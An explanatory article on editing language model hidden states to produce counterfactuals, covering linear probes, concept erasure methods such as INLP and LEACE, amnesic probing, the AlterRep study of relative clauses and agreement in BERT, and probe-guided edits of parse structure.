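# Flipping Concepts in Language Model Representations to Produce Counterfactuals

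## Hidden states, concept directions and what a counterfactual asks

A counterfactual describes what a language model would have computed or written if one thing had been different. The difference may be in a property of the text, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, or whether a biography describes a man or a woman. It may also be in the model itself, such as whether someone has edited it. Rewriting the text by hand can produce counterfactuals, but this is hard because a property like gender shows up in many small cues besides names and pronouns. Researchers have therefore often changed the numbers that the model computes from the text instead.

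### From text to hidden states to a token

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector (a list of numbers) for every token, called the token's hidden state or representation. BERT-base, a Google model used in much of the early research, has twelve layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. The layers mix in information from neighbouring tokens, so the hidden state for "bank" differs between a sentence about rivers and one about loans.

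Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, write the step from the final hidden state *h* to the next token as

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(E h + b).$$

The matrix *E* has one row for every token in the vocabulary, so *Eh* + *b* gives each token a score, called its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of them all. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is therefore about 2.7 times as likely. The model then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. The same text always gives the same logits, so the only randomness comes from the random numbers used in the draw, which are called sampling noise.

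Models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA append the drawn token to the text and then draw the next one. BERT instead fills in a blank using the words on both sides. Experiments on BERT mostly compare the probabilities of candidate words without drawing one.

Researchers test whether hidden states encode a property by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from a hidden state. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the usual linear form as *ŷ* = *g*(*Wh* + *b*), where *W* and *b* are learned from labelled examples. For a two-valued concept such as grammatical number, *W* reduces to a single vector *w*, and the predicted value depends only on which side of a flat boundary the hidden state lies. High accuracy shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, since a hidden state can contain information from earlier processing that no later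 layer uses.

### A concept as a direction

The vector *w* is perpendicular to the probe's boundary and points from one side to the other, for example from singular to plural. The linear subspace hypothesis generalises this idea, holding that human-readable concepts correspond to particular directions or to subspaces spanned by a few directions. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) sets out a version in which a hidden state is a sum of vectors, one for each concept it encodes.

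*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that the strong claim that every feature is a clean, universal direction is almost certainly false for current architectures. Some concepts do behave approximately like directions over a useful range. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the claim that a concept is a direction is well defined only for a specific model, location in the model, definition of the feature and dataset. So "the gender direction" means something like the direction that best separates these labelled biographies at this layer of this model.

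Granting the approximation, any hidden state splits into two parts. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, write *R* for the subspace that the probe directions span and *N* for everything perpendicular to it, so that

$$h = h^{R} + h^{N}.$$

The probes use the part in *R*, and the part in *N* is the remainder. In a toy example, the hidden state is (3, 2), the concept lies along the first axis, and the boundary is at zero. The concept part is (3, 0) and the remainder is (0, 2). Erasing the concept leaves only (0, 2). Flipping it moves the state across the boundary, for example to (−3, 2), without changing the remainder.

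### Erasing by projection

Removing the concept part of a vector is a projection. One projection is enough in the toy example, but usually not in real hidden states, because many directions each carry some trace of the concept. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear probe, projects its direction out of all the vectors, then trains a new one on what remains, repeating until no linear probe beats guessing the most common value.

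INLP was tested on gender in GloVe, an older system that assigns one fixed vector to each word. The training data came from the 7,500 most male-biased words, the 7,500 most female-biased words and 7,500 neutral words. A linear probe distinguished male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy before the procedure and 49.3% after 35 rounds. A small neural network, which can draw curved boundaries, still reached 85.0%. INLP's guarantee covers only linear probes, so this isn't a failure of the method, but it does mean that "erased" is always relative to a class of probes. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear and might recover what a linear probe can't. The guarantee also holds only on average over a dataset, so a linear probe might fail to detect gender across all biographies but still detect it among those of nurses.

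Each round of INLP also removes some information unrelated to the concept, along with the directions it discards. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) finds the least destructive linear erasure, using the fact that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess if and only if every value of the concept has the same average hidden state. The "if" half follows from convexity. For the usual (convex) measures of error, a linear probe's average error is at least what it would be if each hidden state were replaced by the average of its class. If those averages are the same, the probe would then receive the same input for every class, so it can't do better than a constant guess.

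So the task reduces to making the class averages equal while moving the hidden states as little as possible. Among affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift), the smallest change in mean squared distance is

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mu),$$

where *μ* is the overall average. Reading from the right, *W* here is a whitening matrix, which rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions; *P* picks out the part that covaries with the concept; *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling; and the formula subtracts the result from the original vector. The detour through whitening matters because features correlate with one another. A perpendicular projection, which INLP uses, ignores those correlations and moves the data further than necessary.

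*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that LEACE removes at most one direction for a two-valued concept. To erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT's representations, Belrose and colleagues removed 17 dimensions with LEACE, whereas 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left the tags partly readable. When they erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, linear probes for gender fell to chance, while the accuracy of a classifier that predicted the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

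Nonlinear erasure remains harder. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no general method can do it without damage unless we know in detail how the data arose. *MANCE* (Avitan, 2026) gets the best results so far by keeping each small edit close to the region where natural hidden states lie.

### Amnesic probing

Researchers can test whether a model uses a property by erasing it, which a probe alone can't show. If the model relies on the property, its predictions should get worse without it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) erases a property from the hidden states, runs the rest of the model as usual, and measures how its word predictions change.

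"Amnesic Probing" applies INLP to six grammatical and named-entity properties in BERT-base. It uses two controls to check whether a drop in performance comes from removing the property. The first removes the same number of random directions, to test whether any damage of that size would have the same effect. The second gives the model the correct label again, retrains the layer that uses it, and checks whether performance recovers.

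Probes identified the beginnings and ends of phrases with 85% and 83% accuracy, against about 59% for always guessing the more common value, yet erasing this information did not make word prediction worse. Erasing part of speech or dependency labels, which mark a word's grammatical role, made it far worse. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had essentially no correlation with how much erasure harmed word prediction.

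The erasure method itself caused some of that damage. To remove dependency labels, Elazar and colleagues removed 738 directions from 768-dimensional vectors, which leaves little information of any kind. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the experiments with INLP and with gentler methods in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy (%) after erasing the property and, for comparison, after removing the same number of random directions. Without any edit, accuracy is 94.1%.

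| Eraser and study | Dependency labels | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, Elazar and colleagues | 7.1 / 12.3 | 12.3 / 56.5 | 61.9 / 89.7 |
| INLP, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| LEACE, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

In the repeat with INLP, random removal did more harm than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so those two results are not evidence about grammar. LEACE passes the control in all three cases. The finding that BERT uses this information to predict words therefore holds, but the effect is smaller. For dependency labels it shrinks from 87 percentage points to 7. Belrose and colleagues found that larger models were also sensitive to erasing part of speech at every layer. The prediction error of LLaMA 7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE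 and to 3.24 with a cruder eraser, while random erasure left it at 0.69.

### Why researchers turned from erasing to flipping

Even if a method erases a concept perfectly, the resulting hidden state is hard to interpret. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) uses the sentence "The boy with the keys ___ the door", where BERT has to choose between "locks" and "lock". Erasing the subject's grammatical number produces a hidden state that matches no English sentence, because English has no noun that is neither singular nor plural. The model has met nothing like it in training, so if its predictions get worse, the cause may be the missing information or just the unfamiliar input. Swapping singular for plural is easier to interpret, because the new hidden state represents the same sentence with "boys" in place of "boy".

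A second reason to prefer a swap is that we can predict which way the output should move. Erasure can show that a model relies on a property, but it gives us no such prediction. If we change the subject's number from singular to plural, "lock" should become more likely relative to "locks" under the rules of grammar, and we can check whether it does. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues built AlterRep on this reasoning, reusing INLP's directions to flip a concept. Erasure and swapping are closely related mathematically. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) derives a family of erasers, each with a matching swap.

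### Three levels of causal question

The word "counterfactual" has a stricter meaning in the theory of causation than in most of this work. Pearl (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, and questions about aspirin can illustrate all three.

- **Association** is about what goes with what. Do people who take aspirin report fewer headaches an hour later? Records of past behaviour can answer this, whatever the cause.
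- **Intervention** is about what happens if someone acts. If people with headaches take aspirin, how many recover? A randomised trial answers this, and records alone can't, because the people who chose to take aspirin may differ from those who didn't.
- **Counterfactual** questions look back at one case. Someone took aspirin and the headache went away. Would it have gone away anyway?

A trial doesn't settle the last question, because nobody can repeat the same evening for the same person without the pill. In Pearl's scheme, answers at a higher level also answer lower-level questions, but not the other way round.

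Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply the scheme to language models, using the example of refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. A probe that predicts refusal from hidden states shows an association. Replacing the hidden states and finding that the refusal rate changes is an intervention. The counterfactual question is whether the model would have refused a particular request that it complied with, if the same edit had been made.

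The refusal rate doesn't determine whether a particular run that complied would have refused under the edit. Suppose, for illustration, that the model refuses a certain request in 40% of runs before the edit and 60% after it. Those rates are compatible with any share of the originally complying runs, from a third to all of them, switching to refusal.

Unlike a patient with a headache, a language model can in principle be run again with the same sampling noise. But the softmax fixes only the probabilities, not the procedure that turns noise into a token. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues point out that two procedures can give the same result for every interventional distribution but different counterfactuals for a particular text. They therefore choose the Gumbel-max model, which adds a random number to each logit and picks the token with the highest sum.

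Much of the literature uses "counterfactual" more loosely. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues define a counterfactual in a footnote as an altered version of something that is similar in all respects except one. In this sense, a counterfactual representation is an edited vector. Running it through the rest of BERT gives the probabilities that result from the edit, and averaging these probabilities over many sentences supports an interventional claim about the model. A counterfactual claim about one sampled text also requires the sampling noise.

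## Flipping the relative-clause signal in BERT

AlterRep changes BERT's hidden state for a word so that it encodes the word as inside or outside a relative clause, then measures whether this changes BERT's choice of verb. A relative clause describes a noun, as "that my cousin likes" does in "The books that my cousin likes were interesting". English speakers can often leave out "that", which removes the most obvious sign of where the clause begins. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues tried AlterRep on six sizes of BERT.

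### The agreement task

In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", BERT has to fill the blank with "is" or "are". The correct verb is "is", because "skater" is the subject of the main sentence. But the plural noun "officers" is closer to the blank, and a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose "are". Linguists call a misleading noun like this an attractor.

Applying the English rule requires knowing where the relative clause ends. A verb inside the clause agrees with the clause's own subject ("officers love", not "officers loves"), while a verb outside it agrees with the main subject. So if BERT follows the rule, making the blank look like it is inside the clause should raise the probability of "are", and making it look more clearly outside should raise the probability of "is".

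AlterRep aims to change the information about the clause without changing the information about singular and plural. This is a more demanding test than flipping the number of "skater" directly. If that flip changed the verb, it would show only that BERT uses the noun's number to choose the verb's number. Flipping the clause information should change the verb only if BERT combines the position of the clause with the number of the two nouns, as the grammar requires.

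### How AlterRep moves a hidden state

INLP produces eight mutually perpendicular directions, each from a linear probe that separates words inside relative clauses from words outside them. If *w* is the unit vector for one of these directions, *w*ᵀ*h* is how far the hidden state *h* lies along it. The probe classifies the word as inside a relative clause if this number is positive and outside if it is negative. The component of *h* along *w* is *h*ʷ = (*w*ᵀ*h*)*w*, and *h*ᴺ is what remains of *h* after removing all eight components.

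To make a word look as if it were outside a clause, AlterRep keeps the remainder, reverses each component whose sign is wrong, and multiplies all eight components by a number *α*:

$$h^{-} = h^{N} + \alpha \sum_{w} (-1)^{\mathrm{SIGN}(w^{\top}h)}\, h^{w}.$$

SIGN is 1 for zero or a positive number and 0 for a negative one, so the formula reverses the positive components and keeps the direction of the negative ones. The opposite edit, *h*⁺, reverses the negative components instead. Both edits have a simpler form:

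$$h^{\pm} = h^{N} \pm \alpha \sum_{w} |w^{\top}h|\, w.$$

This form also shows why the edit changes every probe's prediction to the intended class. The remainder and the other seven directions are perpendicular to any given *w*, so they add nothing to its probe's score, which is ±*α*|*w*ᵀ*h*|. This score has the intended sign unless the original hidden state lay exactly on the boundary. Ravfogel and colleagues prove this for the probes that INLP trained, treating each boundary as passing through the origin. The proof doesn't cover a new probe trained afterwards. It also doesn't guarantee that BERT's later layers will use the altered state as the probes do, so the experiment has to test that.

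In a small example, a word has the hidden state *h* = (0.5, 2) and the only concept direction is (1, 0), so the word starts on the "inside" side of the boundary.

| Edit | Result | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the concept | (0, 2) | 0.5 |
| Flip to "outside", *α* = 1 (mirror image) | (−0.5, 2) | 1 |
| Flip to "outside", *α* = 4 | (−2, 2) | 2.5 |
| Push further "inside", *α* = 4 | (2, 2) | 1.5 |

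Ravfogel and colleagues used eight directions at once and set *α* = 4, which puts the flipped state four times as far from the boundary as the original. Components that already had the right sign also grow fourfold. The edit therefore does more than mirror the state, and a word that was weakly marked as inside a clause ends up strongly marked as outside one. BERT may not compute such a state for any real sentence.

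Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the experiment with other values of *α* and saw similar trends. At *α* = 8, and to a lesser degree at 6, the error rate also rose somewhat on sentences where the edit should have made no difference. They suggest that edits this large may move the hidden state too far from the states BERT normally produces.

In the test sentences, the blank is outside the relative clause. The "inside" edit therefore has to move most hidden states across the decision boundary, while the "outside" edit mostly exaggerates a signal that was already correct.

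### Training and test sentences

Ravfogel and colleagues used templates to generate training sentences with five types of relative clause.

| Type of clause | Example |
|---|---|
| Object | the conspiracy that the employee welcomed |
| Reduced object | the conspiracy the employee welcomed |
| Passive | the conspiracy that was welcomed by the employee |
| Reduced passive | the conspiracy welcomed by the employee |
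| Subject | the employee that welcomed the conspiracy |

They made 4,800 sentences of each type and two more sets of the same size with nearly the same words but no relative clause. For example, "book" is inside a relative clause in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" but not in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies". Training on both kinds of sentence stops the probe from just learning which words tend to appear in relative clauses. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out that a probe can score well by memorising words.

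All the training verbs are in the past tense. Apart from "was" and "were", English past-tense verbs have the same form in the singular and the plural, so the eight directions should contain little information about number agreement. If they did contain it, AlterRep could change BERT's verb prediction directly rather than through the relative-clause signal.

The test sentences came from a different collection, *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Marvin and Linzen, 2018), which pairs sentences such as "The farmer that the parents love swims" with ungrammatical versions. Ravfogel and colleagues kept only sentences with "is" or "are" as the main verb, because both words are very common. They also added passive clauses, which gave them 1,750 sentences for each construction.

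For every sentence they hid the main verb, ran BERT up to one layer, replaced the hidden state of the blank with its altered version, and let the remaining layers run as usual. They repeated this for each layer separately. The outcome was the probability of error,

$$P(\text{error}) = \frac{P(\text{wrong verb})}{P(\text{wrong verb}) + P(\text{right verb})}.$$

This measure detects small shifts that a count of right and wrong answers would miss, but it doesn't capture changes that scale the probabilities of both verbs equally. For example, if an edit cut the probabilities of "is" and "are" to a hundredth of what they were and gave the rest to nonsense words, the ratio would stay the same.

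### How BERT's verbs changed

The predicted effect appeared in BERT-base, but only when Ravfogel and colleagues edited the middle layers, 5 to 8 out of 12. On sentences with an attractor, making the blank look as if it were inside the clause raised the probability of error from about 8% by at most 14 percentage points, at layer 7, so BERT still strongly favoured the right verb. If BERT had relied entirely on these eight directions to determine which noun the verb agrees with, the edit should have switched nouns almost completely, raising the error to something like 92%. The largest observed increase was roughly a sixth of that rise.

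The opposite edit lowered the error by at most 2 points, at layer 6, and the error bars before and after overlapped. BERT already preferred the right verb in 95% of these sentences, so there was little room for improvement. Ravfogel and colleagues looked separately at the sentences where BERT had originally preferred the wrong verb. On these the error fell by up to 16 points, again at layer 6, and in up to 30% of them BERT's preference switched to the right verb. This suggests that some of BERT's original mistakes came from a weak or wrong signal about where the clause ended. The evidence is slightly weaker than for the increase in error, because sentences chosen for their wrong answers have more room to improve than to get worse, whatever the edit.

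Ravfogel and colleagues also tested whether directions learned from one of the five clause types work on sentences with another, as they should if BERT has a general notion of being inside a relative clause. They did, with the same overall pattern but smaller effects. The researchers conclude that BERT's representations of the five types are partly shared and partly specific to each type.

Newer models show a similar mixture. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) used Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to study relative clauses, questions and other constructions in which a phrase appears away from its usual place. They replaced the concept component with the one from another sentence that had the desired structure, rather than multiplying it by a fixed number. This replacement keeps the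 component's size within the range that real sentences produce. Directions learned from some constructions transferred well to others and much less to unrelated tasks. Relative clauses and embedded questions, such as "I know who the man liked", generalised noticeably less than the rest.

### Controls

Like amnesic probing, AlterRep needs a comparison with random directions, so Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten sets of randomly chosen directions. In BERT-base, these produced very small changes in a few cases and no pattern that matched the predictions. The random edits used the same number of directions as the real ones, but they didn't necessarily move the hidden state as far, because the distance depends on the size of the hidden state's original components along those directions.

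The other check used the real directions on sentences where the grammar predicts no change:

- "The officers that love the skaters ___ nice" contains a relative clause, but both nouns are plural, so the verb is "are" whichever noun it follows.
- "The officer ___ nice" has no relative clause and no second noun.
- "The bankers knew the officer ___ nice" has a clause inside a clause, but not a relative one.

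Ravfogel and colleagues found no significant change in any of these groups. The edit therefore doesn't simply push BERT towards the wrong verb or towards the plural. The result for the "bankers" sentences also suggests that the directions don't mark every kind of embedded clause. If they did, BERT might have started to agree with "bankers".

These controls leave out prepositional phrases, as in "The officer near the skaters ___ nice". *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) traces the features that a language model uses to keep track of whether the subject is singular or plural across an intervening phrase. The features used for relative clauses and those used for prepositional phrases overlapped by over 85%, and many detected the start of either kind of phrase. If BERT works in a similar way, AlterRep's directions may encode something broader than relative clauses, such as being inside any phrase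 that separates a subject from its verb. The experiment would still show that BERT uses this information correctly, but "relative clause" would be too narrow a name for it.

The number of directions mattered little in most layers. But in the embedding layer, where BERT has not yet mixed in any context, editing with 32 or 64 directions instead of eight also changed the error on control sentences. Ravfogel and colleagues suspect that this layer contains some spurious cue to agreement, but did not investigate further.

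### Readable in every layer, used in the middle ones

Only edits to the middle layers changed the verb in the predicted way, even though probes detected whether a word was inside a relative clause with over 90% accuracy in every layer above the embeddings, for all five clause types. Probe accuracy alone would therefore not have shown that layer 7 matters more than layer 2 or layer 11.

The other sizes of BERT mostly showed the same contrast. The table lists the layers where the results fit the prediction better than the results from random directions did.

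| Model | Layers | Size of hidden state | Layers with the predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 24 | 1,024 | 12–17 |
| BERT-base | 12 | 768 | 5–8 |
| BERT-medium | 8 | 512 | 4 and 5 |
| BERT-small | 4 | 512 | 2 |
| BERT-mini | 4 | 256 | 3 |
| BERT-tiny | 2 | 128 | none |

In the smaller models, only the "inside" edit worked as predicted, and random directions had a larger effect than in BERT-base.

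One likely reason the middle layers matter is that information moves between words as it passes up through the network. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) traced singular and plural through BERT and found that the information reaches its destination at particular layers, passing through other words on the way. AlterRep changes only the representation of the blank. After an early edit, later layers may recover the clause boundary from the surrounding words, which still encode it correctly. By the time of a late edit, BERT may already have retrieved the number of "skater" and no longer use the boundary. In either case, the boundary would be easy to detect with a probe, but editing it would have no effect. This explanation fits the results, but Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment doesn't test it.

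Other language models also show a gap between what a probe can recover and how the model behaves. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recover the grammatical structure of sentences from 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They then tested whether models whose structure was easier to recover were better at preferring grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. For subject–verb agreement, their main probe's accuracy explained less than 1% of the variation between models in this preference. On particularly hard sets of sentences, they also checked whether the probe had found the relevant link, such as the one between subject and verb. The probe's success matched the model's only 40–60% of the time, about what guessing would give.

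### Why a null result says little

Ravfogel and colleagues warn against concluding too much from the layers where the intervention had no effect. A predicted change in the verb shows that BERT uses the information, but if nothing changes, BERT may still use it in a form that linear probes can't find. This is a real possibility for syntax, because *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* describes a probe with curved boundaries that recovered grammatical structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

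A null result can also come from looking in the wrong place, as happened in a follow-up on the same sentences. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (Hao and Linzen, 2023) flipped the number of the main subject in BERT-base instead of the clause boundary. Like AlterRep's main setting, it used eight INLP directions and moved each component to four times its original distance on the other side.

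Hao and Linzen first trained their probes on the hidden state of the subject, and edits to layers 10 to 12 had no effect. When they trained the probes at the position of the main verb instead and edited layer 12, BERT's accuracy fell to 7.6%, which showed that BERT still used a linear encoding of number there, but at a different word. They conclude that their method can never prove that BERT does *not* use a linear encoding of a feature. The same limit applies to the layers where AlterRep's edits had little or no effect.

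Hao and Linzen's largest effects were also far bigger than AlterRep's. Editing every word's representation at layer 8 cut BERT's share of correct verbs from 91.7% to 15.4%. Editing only the subject's representation at that layer left 57.5% correct, partly because other words in some sentences also show whether the subject is singular or plural. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", for example, "admires" shows that "author" is singular. Hao and Linzen got similar results from 25 versions of BERT trained from different random starting points.

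They describe the effects in Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment as marginal and infer that the linear signal is only a small part of how BERT represents the feature. The effects could also be small because AlterRep changed a single word, so the rest of the sentence contradicted the edit, and because it changed a fact about sentence structure that affects the verb only indirectly. The two experiments differ in both respects, so their effect sizes don't show how much of BERT's knowledge of clauses is linear.

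Hao and Linzen also looked for damage that comparing "is" and "are" would not reveal. Flipping the number directions had no effect on BERT's predictions for words other than nouns and verbs. Flipping eight random directions raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by a factor of 52.8 on average. So AlterRep's finding that random directions barely changed the choice between "is" and "are" doesn't mean that such edits are harmless. Canby, Davies and colleagues have since measured AlterRep's side effects more systematically.

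### Agreement in larger models

AlterRep's results are five years old and come from models that are tiny by current standards. Flipping still works on much larger models, at least for grammatical number. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) found a single axis that controls subject–verb agreement in each of six models, from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Qwen2.5 (32 billion). After "The key next to the cabinets", reflecting the hidden state through this axis cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. When Schiffman applied the edit at every step of text generation, GPT-2 Medium continued the Declaration of Independence with "all men is created equal".

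The difference in strength comes partly from how the two methods choose their directions. Schiffman's method looks for directions along which the hidden states vary and which also affect the choice between singular and plural verbs. Ravfogel and colleagues chose theirs without reference to agreement, so their procedure didn't ensure that the verb would change.

Other researchers have studied individual components rather than directions. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, traced the main route for agreement in Pythia-1b to 18 neurons and one attention head, a component that carries information from one word to another. The model learned agreement within the first 2% of its training, but early on it used two other heads. A finding about which part of a network matters, such as AlterRep's finding about the middle layers, may therefore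 hold only for one model at one point in training, even when the behaviour stays the same.

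## Moving a hidden state until a probe reads a different parse

AlterRep moves a hidden state along a few fixed directions. A more flexible method changes the hidden state in small steps, in whatever direction brings the probe's output closer to a chosen target. *What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021) used this method to change the grammatical structure that a probe predicts from BERT's hidden states, then checked whether BERT's own predictions changed to match.

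### Sentences with two readings

"The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling" has two parses, or grammatical structures that a reader can assign to it. If the woman saw both of them falling, the missing word is "were". If "and" joins two separate statements (the woman saw the boy, and the dog was falling), the missing word is "was". Both parses fit the same words, so switching between them doesn't require rewriting the sentence.

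Tucker and colleagues built four sets of such sentences from templates. They used two with a version of BERT-large that fills in blanks, and two with a BERT model that was further trained to answer questions by picking out a stretch of the text.

| Model | Example | What the parse decides | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fills blanks | The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling. | "were" or "was" | 243 |
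| Fills blanks | When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran. | an adverb ("immediately") or a noun or pronoun ("she") | 60 |
| Answers questions | The tall men and poor women who were corrupt paid the politician. Who was corrupt? | both groups or only the women | 192 |
| Answers questions | The girl saw the boy with the telescope. Who had the telescope? | the girl or the boy | 144 |

### Reading a parse from hidden states

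A parse can be drawn as a tree that links the words, and a two-way probe can't report a whole tree. Tucker and colleagues therefore used a distance probe, which John Hewitt and Christopher Manning designed in 2019. It predicts how many links separate two words in the tree, by multiplying the difference between their hidden states by a learned matrix *B* and taking the squared length of the result:

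$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2.$$

In the first example, "boy" and "dog" are usually drawn one link apart if they form a pair. If they belong to separate statements, they are three links apart, because the path runs from "boy" to "saw" to "falling" to "dog".

Hewitt and Manning's other probe predicts a word's depth, its distance from the top of the tree. Tucker and colleagues also built distance probes with two and three layers, which can read nonlinear encodings. They trained all four probes on every layer of both models, using 5,000 entries from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed sentences.

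### The search

1. Run the model up to some layer and copy the hidden states of all the words in the sentence. Call the original *z* and the copy *z′*.
2. Choose one of the two parses, *T′*, and work out what a perfect probe would report for it.
3. Run the probe on *z′* and compute the loss, which measures how far its output is from that target. For the linear distance probe and a sentence of *n* words, Hewitt and Manning's loss is

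$$L = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\left| d_{T'}(i,j) - d_B(z'_i, z'_j)^2 \right|,$$

   where *d*_T′(*i*, *j*) is the number of links between words *i* and *j* in the chosen parse.

4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to *z′*. For each number in *z′*, the gradient gives how fast the loss would rise if that number increased. Move *z′* slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the loss has failed to improve for 5,000 updates in a row.
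6. Replace *z* with *z′*, run the remaining layers, and compare the predictions with the original ones.

Training a probe works the same way, except that it updates the probe and keeps the hidden states fixed, while this search updates the hidden state and keeps both the probe and the language model fixed. Tucker and colleagues used Adam, a common optimiser, with a learning rate of 0.0001. A search took less than a minute on one graphics card. In brief tests, stopping after as few as 50 updates without improvement gave similar results.

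They ran the search once for each parse of every sentence. The two runs start from the same hidden states and use the same probe, so any difference between their results comes from the target parse.

### Where BERT's predictions followed

For the blank-filling model, Tucker and colleagues compared probabilities within a short list of candidate words. With the three-layer distance probe, editing toward the plural parse significantly raised the probability of plural verbs in layers 6 to 14, among others. In layers 4 to 21, it raised that probability more than editing toward the singular parse did. On the sentences about the vet, the two parses had significantly different effects in layers 5 to 19, again in the expected direction. In one of these sentences, BERT predicted "it" or "they" before the edit, and the adverb parse made words like "suddenly" more likely. The linear distance probe had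 weaker effects.

AlterRep had its predicted effect on BERT-large in a narrower range, layers 12 to 17. One possible reason is that Tucker and colleagues edited every word in the sentence, whereas AlterRep edited only the blank and left the original structure in the surrounding words.

The significance tests show that the effect had a consistent direction, but they probably overstate the amount of independent evidence. The 243 sentences in the first set are all the combinations of three options in each of five slots, so many of them are nearly identical.

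Edits with the depth probe had no consistent effect, even though this probe also read the parse well. Tucker and colleagues concluded that BERT relies on something like distances in the tree.

The approach also works on models that read from left to right. When such a model has read only "Even though the band left the party", "the party" could be either what the band left or the subject of the next verb. In *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022) trained probes to read unfinished parses from GPT-2 and used them to steer its predictions.

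### Could the search just be fooling the probe?

The same kind of search can produce adversarial examples, which are pictures that look unchanged to a person but that an image classifier mislabels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that even a linear classifier is vulnerable. Their classifier distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. The error rate rose to 99% when they shifted every pixel by a quarter of its range, in whichever direction most favored the wrong label. To a person, the pattern they added looked unrelated to the difference between a 3 and a 7.

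Their explanation is that many small changes add up. Suppose that a linear probe reads 1,024 numbers, with weights of 0.05 or −0.05. Shifting each number by 0.02 in the direction that raises the probe's score increases the score by 1,024 × 0.05 × 0.02, or about 1. Shifts of the same size in random directions mostly cancel out and typically change the score by about 0.03. A gradient search finds the shifts that add up, so it might change the probe's output without changing the grammatical information that BERT uses.

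Tucker and colleagues reply that attacks on image classifiers are designed to produce a wrong answer, while their search targets a parse that the sentence allows. But the search may still end at a hidden state that BERT would never compute for that parse.

The results are stronger evidence than the choice of target that the edits do more than exploit a quirk of the probe. The search never uses BERT's word predictions, so there is no reason to expect an edit that exploited only such a quirk to make "were" more likely under one parse than under the other. The quirk could still affect BERT's later layers, since Goodfellow and colleagues note that one adversarial example often fools several separately trained classifiers. But to explain the results, it would have to shift BERT's predictions in the grammatically correct direction, on two kinds of sentence and across many layers.

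Tucker and colleagues also argue that an edit is informative if it changes the probe's output but not the model's. This result means the probe and the model don't rely on the same features of the hidden state.

### When the probe changes and the model does not

The trees that the probes read from the question-answering model's edited hidden states had the intended structure, but the model's answers didn't change to match. For all four probes, the choice of layer affected the answers more than the choice of parse did. Tucker and colleagues suggested that this model may not use syntax to answer questions, but acknowledged that their results couldn't prove it.

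A follow-up by Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, found another explanation. If a hidden state contains the same information twice, the probe may learn to read one copy while the model's later layers use the other. The search then changes only the copy that the probe reads. The paper found that such duplication is common. In a question-answering version of BERT-base, the first half of the 768-number hidden state contained an estimated 2.7 nats (a unit of information) about a word's depth in the tree, the second half 2.8, and the whole vector also 2.8.

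To fix this, they hid a random part of the hidden state from the probe at each training step, a technique called dropout, so that the probe had to learn to use every copy. With 40% hidden, edits with the depth probe clearly changed the verbs the blank-filling model predicted. The question-answering model's answers now followed the parse too, on all three kinds of question they tried. So the negative results from 2021 may reflect what the probes had learned to read rather than what the models use. The comparison isn't exact, because the later experiments used smaller models and trained the probes for longer. Dropout also made the probes worse at parsing, so the most accurate probe isn't necessarily the best one for guiding edits.

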